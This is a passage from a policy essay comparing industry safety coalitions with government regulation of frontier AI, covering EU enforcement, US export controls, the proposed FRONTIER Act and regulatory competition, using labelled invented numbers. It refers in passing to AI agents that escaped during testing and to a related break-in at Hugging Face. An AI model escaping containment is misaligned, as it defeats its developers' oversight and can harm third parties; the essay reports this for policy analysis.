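American states have passed narrower laws, and Congress is considering federal ones. Tam lists when the state laws take effect. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan is the fullest account of the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July.

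| Rules | Main duties of frontier developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect models from attack | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| **California** | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York** | Disclosure and incident reports, broadly like California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
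| **Illinois** | Disclosure, incident reports and annual independent audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| **US testing framework** | Give the government early access to the most capable models, nominally by choice | Finished in August, text unpublished |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Frameworks, incident reports, audits and, for the largest companies, continuous outside verification | Bill before the House |
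| **Australia** | Security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, published frameworks, updates as standards change | Government plan without a draft law or start date |

The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, while another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Receiving a request did not imply that a company had broken the law.

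OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their runaway agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A coalition that received the same inadequate answers could ask again or expel the company, whereas the Commission can fine it or exclude its models from a market of about 450 million people.

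However, how well penalties deter companies depends on their size. In the example of five developers, a company that stayed outside the coalition was $2 billion better off than one that joined. The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, exceeds $2 billion only for companies with turnover above about $67 billion, so it would deter Alphabet more than it would deter a younger developer, though losing the European market would deter both.

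The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines are smaller. A developer that breached one duty for a whole year would owe at most $365 million, at $1 million a day, while a safety measure in the example costs $5 billion. The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying the order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

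Even without such a law, the US government has already restricted access to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

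### Which companies and activities the rules reach

A coalition's rules can apply to its members in every country, but they don't bind anyone else. A state can bind every company that wants access to its market, including those that would never join a coalition. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers that apply to providers wherever they are based. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those that received requests in August. The AI Act also binds Meta, which has stayed out of plans for a joint standards body.

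Open-weight developers are harder for regulators to reach. According to Arab48, the most capable models must meet the EU's requirements on large-scale risks even if they have an open licence. But a developer that earns nothing in Europe loses little by ignoring the Commission, and people in Europe can still download its model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right points. Chip supply is probably one of those points.

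A second gap is developers' internal activity. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemptions put testing outside the law. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers the kind of accident that harmed Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, because its frameworks, risk reports and emergency orders all cover a developer's internal use of its own models.

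Even so, the bill mainly covers very large accidents. It defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A developer might have to report a break-in like July's as a loss of control, but ten thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would fall below the threshold, as they do in the Frontier Model Forum's scope. The EU's list of risks is wider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

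### When one market's rules change conduct everywhere

Companies sometimes follow a large market's rules in every country because that is cheaper than running separate operations. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect and, in her 2020 book of that name, lists five conditions for it: a large market, strict rules, regulators able to enforce them, a regulated target that cannot easily move away (such as consumers), and a product that is costly to make in different versions.

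Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $12 billion a year in Europe. It would pay $8 billion to follow a European safety rule everywhere, or $3 billion to follow it only in its European product. Both options cost less than leaving the European market. The developer will follow the rule everywhere only if maintaining a separate European product would cost more than another $5 billion.

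How coalitions compare with national regulation depends on the type of rule. A company trains a model once and serves many countries with it, so rules about training, securing the weights or containing test agents tend to protect people everywhere. A rule that forced OpenAI to contain its agents to protect Europe would also protect a clinic in Kenya. Published safety frameworks also help people in other countries, since anyone can read what a Californian law makes a developer disclose. But a developer can much more easily limit filters and warnings to one country, and a confidential incident report to one government may never reach another.

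A small market has less influence. If the same developer earned $1 billion in Australia, it would leave rather than spend $3 billion on a special Australian version. But it would probably stay if most of the Australian duties matched ones it already followed in Europe. The duties in Piper Alderman's account of the plan resemble the EU's, but Australia has not yet decided which companies count as frontier developers or what independent evaluation will involve. Copying a larger market's definitions would keep companies' costs down, but Australia would be accepting choices its voters had no part in.

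One country's decision can also make a product unavailable in other countries. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June controls on Fable 5 as a ban on its use by foreigners. If a company can't readily tell foreign users from domestic ones, a rule meant for one group ends up applying to both.

### Knowledge and speed

Developers know more about their models than regulators do. In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. In the United States, PYMNTS reports, the former Biden adviser Saif Khan told Politico that the Trump administration had not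 hired the experts it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

Regulators can draw on outside expertise. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who can alert the AI Office to dangers and help it evaluate models. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Regulators also have a right to information, while a coalition may employ better engineers but learns only what each member chooses to reveal. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes EU rules, in force since 10 August, on how providers must open their models to the Commission and how the Commission appoints outside experts.

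Developers can agree on safety measures faster than governments can regulate, but their speed depends on the measure. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have longer to comply. In early December 2026, nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission had still only asked for information. Developers signed the White House Accord less than three months after the break-in. They settled on audits quickly, but limits on the pace of development remain a proposal.

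Officials can move faster than any coalition when they use powers they already have, as the Commerce Department did in June. But decisions made that quickly can be poorly prepared, and the government reversed the June decision within three weeks. The FRONTIER Act is meant to combine speed with care. An official could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless a new finding justified renewal. The developer could challenge a final order in court.

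### Capture and democratic legitimacy

Companies already run the coalitions, and they can also capture a government by lobbying, by supplying most of its information, or by threatening to leave the country. A White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed it, which suggests that influence on governments can matter as much as a seat on a coalition's board.

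Experts can have divided interests too. The EU's panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which now works inside OpenAI as one of its assessors. The Commission publishes the experts' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see such ties. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could easily do the same.

A statute has a claim to legitimacy that no private agreement has, because voters can remove the people who wrote it. They might now do so over AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterm elections. European law also lets outsiders raise concerns with the regulator. The AI Office takes complaints from businesses that build on general-purpose models and has a secure channel for whistleblowers.

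Much of what the US government does to frontier developers has no such basis. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June executive order, which called for the testing framework, relies on broad discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Because the government has not published it, outsiders do not know which models it covers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that the framework may stop developers from sharing models with other governments. This would matter greatly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute relies on developers to volunteer their models.

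Discretion of this kind can also punish caution. In February 2026, according to Harris and Cho, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued. One court permanently blocked one of the government's designations, but an appeals court let another stand, so the Defense Department can still drop the company's products. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a White House official, expects to use export controls again against companies that do not "cooperate". A coalition has no elected members, but it cannot penalize a company in these ways. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk by making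 its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

Domestic voting does not help people abroad either. In the example, the state weighs only the harm to its own residents and ignores the three-quarters that falls on people elsewhere.

| | Industry coalition | National regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of harm counted** | Members' own losses, 15% in the example | Residents' losses, 25% in the example |
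| **Coverage across borders** | Members everywhere, but nobody else | Any company that wants the market; weak on foreign open-weight models |
| **Power to compel** | Contracts, deposits and expulsion, if members agree to them | Fines, orders and removal from the market |
| **Technical knowledge** | Deep, but members choose what to share | Shallower, with a legal right to information |
| **Speed** | Months for easy promises, uncertain for costly ones | Years for a new law, days for an executive order |
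| **Capture by industry** | Built in, unless outsiders hold power | Through lobbying, information and threats to leave |
| **Democratic legitimacy** | None of its own | Strong for residents under a published law, weak for foreigners |

### States that compete to deregulate

States can face a dilemma much like the one facing developers. Suppose states A and B each bear a quarter of the world's harm and each host one developer. Either state can require its developer to take the $20 billion measure, which prevents $100 billion of harm. A state that does this alone loses $10 billion of advantage to its rival. If both do it, neither gains an advantage. The numbers, again invented, are each state's net gain in billions of dollars.

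| Invented numbers | B requires the measure | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires the measure** | A gains 30, B gains 30 | A loses 5, B gains 35 |
| **A does not** | A gains 35, B loses 5 | Both gain 0 |

Without the rivalry, each state would require the measure whatever the other did, because its residents would gain $25 billion at a cost of $20 billion. With the rivalry, each state does $5 billion better by refusing, so both refuse and neither gains anything. Both states regulate only if the advantage at stake is worth less than $5 billion.

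*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments greatly overestimate this advantage. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. One example is Senator Ted Cruz's argument that America should beat China by innovating faster, without "European-style regulations". Developers have used similar language. In 2025 submissions to the US government, OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google asked for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models.

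Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, though on less evidence because Chinese officials deliberate in private. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept security assessments and strict controls on content, but dropped a draft requirement that all such services obtain a licence first.

According to Abiri, the belief rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts. The gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so the advantage gained by deregulating disappears quickly. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation. Abiri cites reviews of environmental rules which found that the rules had small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encouraged cleaner technology. The third is that speed makes a country safer. Abiri thinks speed makes it less safe, because without oversight, cyberattacks and disinformation spread in the near term,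 help with biological weapons spreads after that, and in the long run developers race to deploy systems that nobody can control. In the example, this would mean that the lead is worth less than $10 billion, the measure costs less than $20 billion, and residents bear more of the harm than their governments think.

There are several strong objections to Abiri's argument. A lead of a few months may matter a great deal if AI helps to build its successors, so a small and shrinking gap does not prove that the lead has little value. A gap in average test scores can also hide a larger one in abilities that matter for security, such as cyberattacks, where Epoch AI found a longer lag. And if capabilities spread as fast as Abiri says, a state that restrains its own developers will soon face the same dangers from foreign models. This last objection is weakest against rules that protect people regardless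 of who made the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Gan's work also supports Abiri, since it finds that a leader's restraint slows a follower who copies the leader.

The evidence on whether regulation slows innovation depends on the rule. RANE warned in June that the new American restrictions could slow innovation and hand a victory to Chinese competitors. Those restrictions abruptly ordered the withdrawal of two products, so the warning doesn't necessarily apply to the "well-designed" rules that Abiri defends. But the claim that well-designed rules speed up AI development relies partly on what companies report and on a distant analogy between environmental law and software that improves every few months.

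Since 2025, rivalry has not stopped the EU from enforcing its law or Australia from planning one, and in Washington it has encouraged some kinds of control. Trump said in December 2025 that America would not keep its lead with 50 states making rules, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025). Six months later, he restricted two leading American models. The two decisions are consistent for a government concerned mainly with national security, which wants to control who uses powerful models but relies largely on companies' promises to build them carefully.

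### AI safety as a global public good

Governments may want protection from dangerous AI even if they refuse to regulate alone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) compares this protection with other public goods, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. As with those goods, each country has a reason to wait for others to provide it.

Some countries will pay for a safety measure even if others don't. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough to provide the good whatever the others do. If a $20 billion measure prevents $100 billion of harm, a state that would bear a quarter of that harm gains $5 billion after paying the full cost, and people elsewhere receive $75 billion of protection for free. If the measure cost $40 billion, paying for it alone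 would cost the state more than it gained. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately may intensify the race between them, which would make their standards less effective.

How much one state can do alone depends on the safety problem. If its scientists discover how to contain AI agents reliably and publish the method, every developer can use it. But if the danger is that one careless developer loses control of a system, a state can restrain its own companies and the world's safety will still depend on the least careful government.

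Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes AI more capable, and some requires advanced AI. A state may therefore hesitate to share a safety method with a rival, even though it would benefit if the rival's systems were safer. Selective sharing turns safety knowledge from a public good into a club good, which members can keep from others.

The paper raises two further concerns about the comparison. Talk of shared responsibility could obscure that a few developers and states create most of the danger, and safety conditions could keep poorer countries from using AI for development. Charging those who cause the risk, as one would charge a polluter, and helping poorer countries test and use models can address these concerns. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not test whether the label changes what governments do. Decades of climate talks have shown that a good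 label does not solve free riding.

### Agreements between states

If two states each bore a quarter of the harm, they would together count $50 billion of it, enough to justify requiring both their developers to take the $40 billion measure. Each state would pay $40 billion and gain $50 billion. But with four such states, only two would join, as with the five developers. Each member of a group of three would gain $35 billion after costs, while a member that left would gain $50 billion if the other two continued.

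States have better tools than companies for enlarging such a group. They can make safety a condition of access to their joint market, which would also bind developers whose own governments refuse to sign. This is a version of the penalty on non-members in Nordhaus's climate club. States can also make promises that companies cannot, such as compensation for victims in other countries, which the Paris call mentions. But each state still has to trust the others to enforce the terms against their own companies, and a government that values its national lead has a reason to ignore violations by its own companies.

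Common tests would be a more modest first step. Christoph describes an international network, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, that is developing shared methods for evaluating models. If regulators in one country can rely on another's results, developers don't have to repeat the same test for each country, and small states gain evidence they could not afford to produce. This works only if governments are allowed to share what they learn, so the secrecy of the American framework is also a problem for other countries.

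### Industry rules under public supervision

A state could require more if safety measures were cheaper. Suppose developers jointly found a way to get the benefit of the $40 billion measure for $24 billion. They would still refuse to adopt it, because they count only $15 billion of that benefit, but the state would now require it, because it counts $25 billion. Combining developers' knowledge with public authority can therefore achieve more than either does alone, which is the best argument for co-regulation.

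The EU already accepts a voluntary code as one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models after consulting companies and others, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Signatories must still obey the Act, but Christoph reports that the Commission says it will trust them more and send non-signatories more requests for information. Meta, the most prominent developer to refuse, must show its compliance in another way. Easier compliance is the kind of private benefit that can hold a coalition together, although avoiding extra paperwork alone is unlikely to be worth the $2 billion in the example.

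If a provider under scrutiny offers to reduce a risk, the European Commission may also make the offer legally binding and end its inquiry. The developer could then not rewrite the commitment alone, as it can with most commitments in the existing coalitions. The Commission says its first choice is private compliance talks, and it holds its formal powers in reserve. Talks are quick and inexpensive, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they produce firm commitments or vague assurances.

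The FRONTIER Act would put private inspectors under public supervision. The largest developers it covers would have to retain an independent verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. The government would license these organisations, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. Each developer would still choose its own verifier, so verifiers would still have an incentive to be lenient, but one that lost its licence would lose its whole business. The bill also requires an annual report on how independent verifiers are from the AI industry. SAFA's planned standards for auditors could help officials decide whom to license, much as FINRA writes rules under a federal agency's supervision.

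How well supervision works depends on the test officials apply. According to Trahan's office, verifiers would ask whether a developer's precautions are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $200 billion of benefits and $150 billion of expected harm, and a $5 billion measure would remove $100 billion of the harm. The model would pass without the measure. A better test would be whether the developer had taken every precaution worth its cost to society. If officials adopted industry standards, they would also adopt the developers' view of what is worth paying for, and so write the 15% share into law.

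### How the threat of law changes voluntary rules

Companies may regulate themselves to avoid a stricter law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that choose how much to cut pollution before the public decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort and money, so people won't campaign if companies have already cut enough pollution. The easier it is to campaign, the more companies must cut to prevent it.

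Suppose residents value a law requiring the $20 billion measure at $25 billion, and a successful campaign for it would cost them $8 billion in time and money. They will not campaign if voluntary measures already give them the $17 billion difference. Developers can therefore avert the law by doing 68% as much as it would require, which would cost $13.6 billion if costs fall in proportion. If the campaign cost residents more than $25 billion, developers could do nothing and still avoid the law.

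Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea with the same federal inventory of toxic chemicals that King and Lenox used. Emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that companies responded to the threat of regulation. Membership is an imperfect measure of that threat, because those states may differ in other ways that reduce pollution.

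The paper also showed that, under certain conditions, heading off a law with voluntary measures leaves both companies and the public better off, because nobody has to pay for the political fight. In the example, residents do equally well either way, since they gain $17 billion from the voluntary measures, or $25 billion from the law minus $8 billion for the campaign. Developers save $6.4 billion. The result changes when harm crosses borders. The law would have prevented $75 billion of harm to people in other countries, while the voluntary measures prevent $51 billion. People abroad, who had no vote on the law, are therefore $24 billion worse off under the voluntary measures.

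The bargain also depends on the public seeing what it gets. Voters can measure emissions from a chimney more easily than they can judge the containment of an AI agent, so developers may do what looks reassuring. Responsible Care may have reassured critics of the chemical industry in this way. The White House Accord could do the same if the public learned little from its audits. It could instead prepare for legislation by training auditors and showing officials which controls work.

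One sign of how coalitions differ from national regulation is whether companies offer voluntary measures in exchange for an end to stronger rules. Abiri records that in 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government while criticising the "patchwork" of state bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the federal government has since tried to remove those state rules without passing a law, through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Direct pressure has worked at least once. A Utah bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

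Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different laws. But if Congress stops states from going further, developers no longer need to exceed the federal minimum to satisfy state legislators. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November under which more protective state laws would survive. Developers would then still face the threat of stricter state laws.

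Campaigning for a federal law should become easier in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster.
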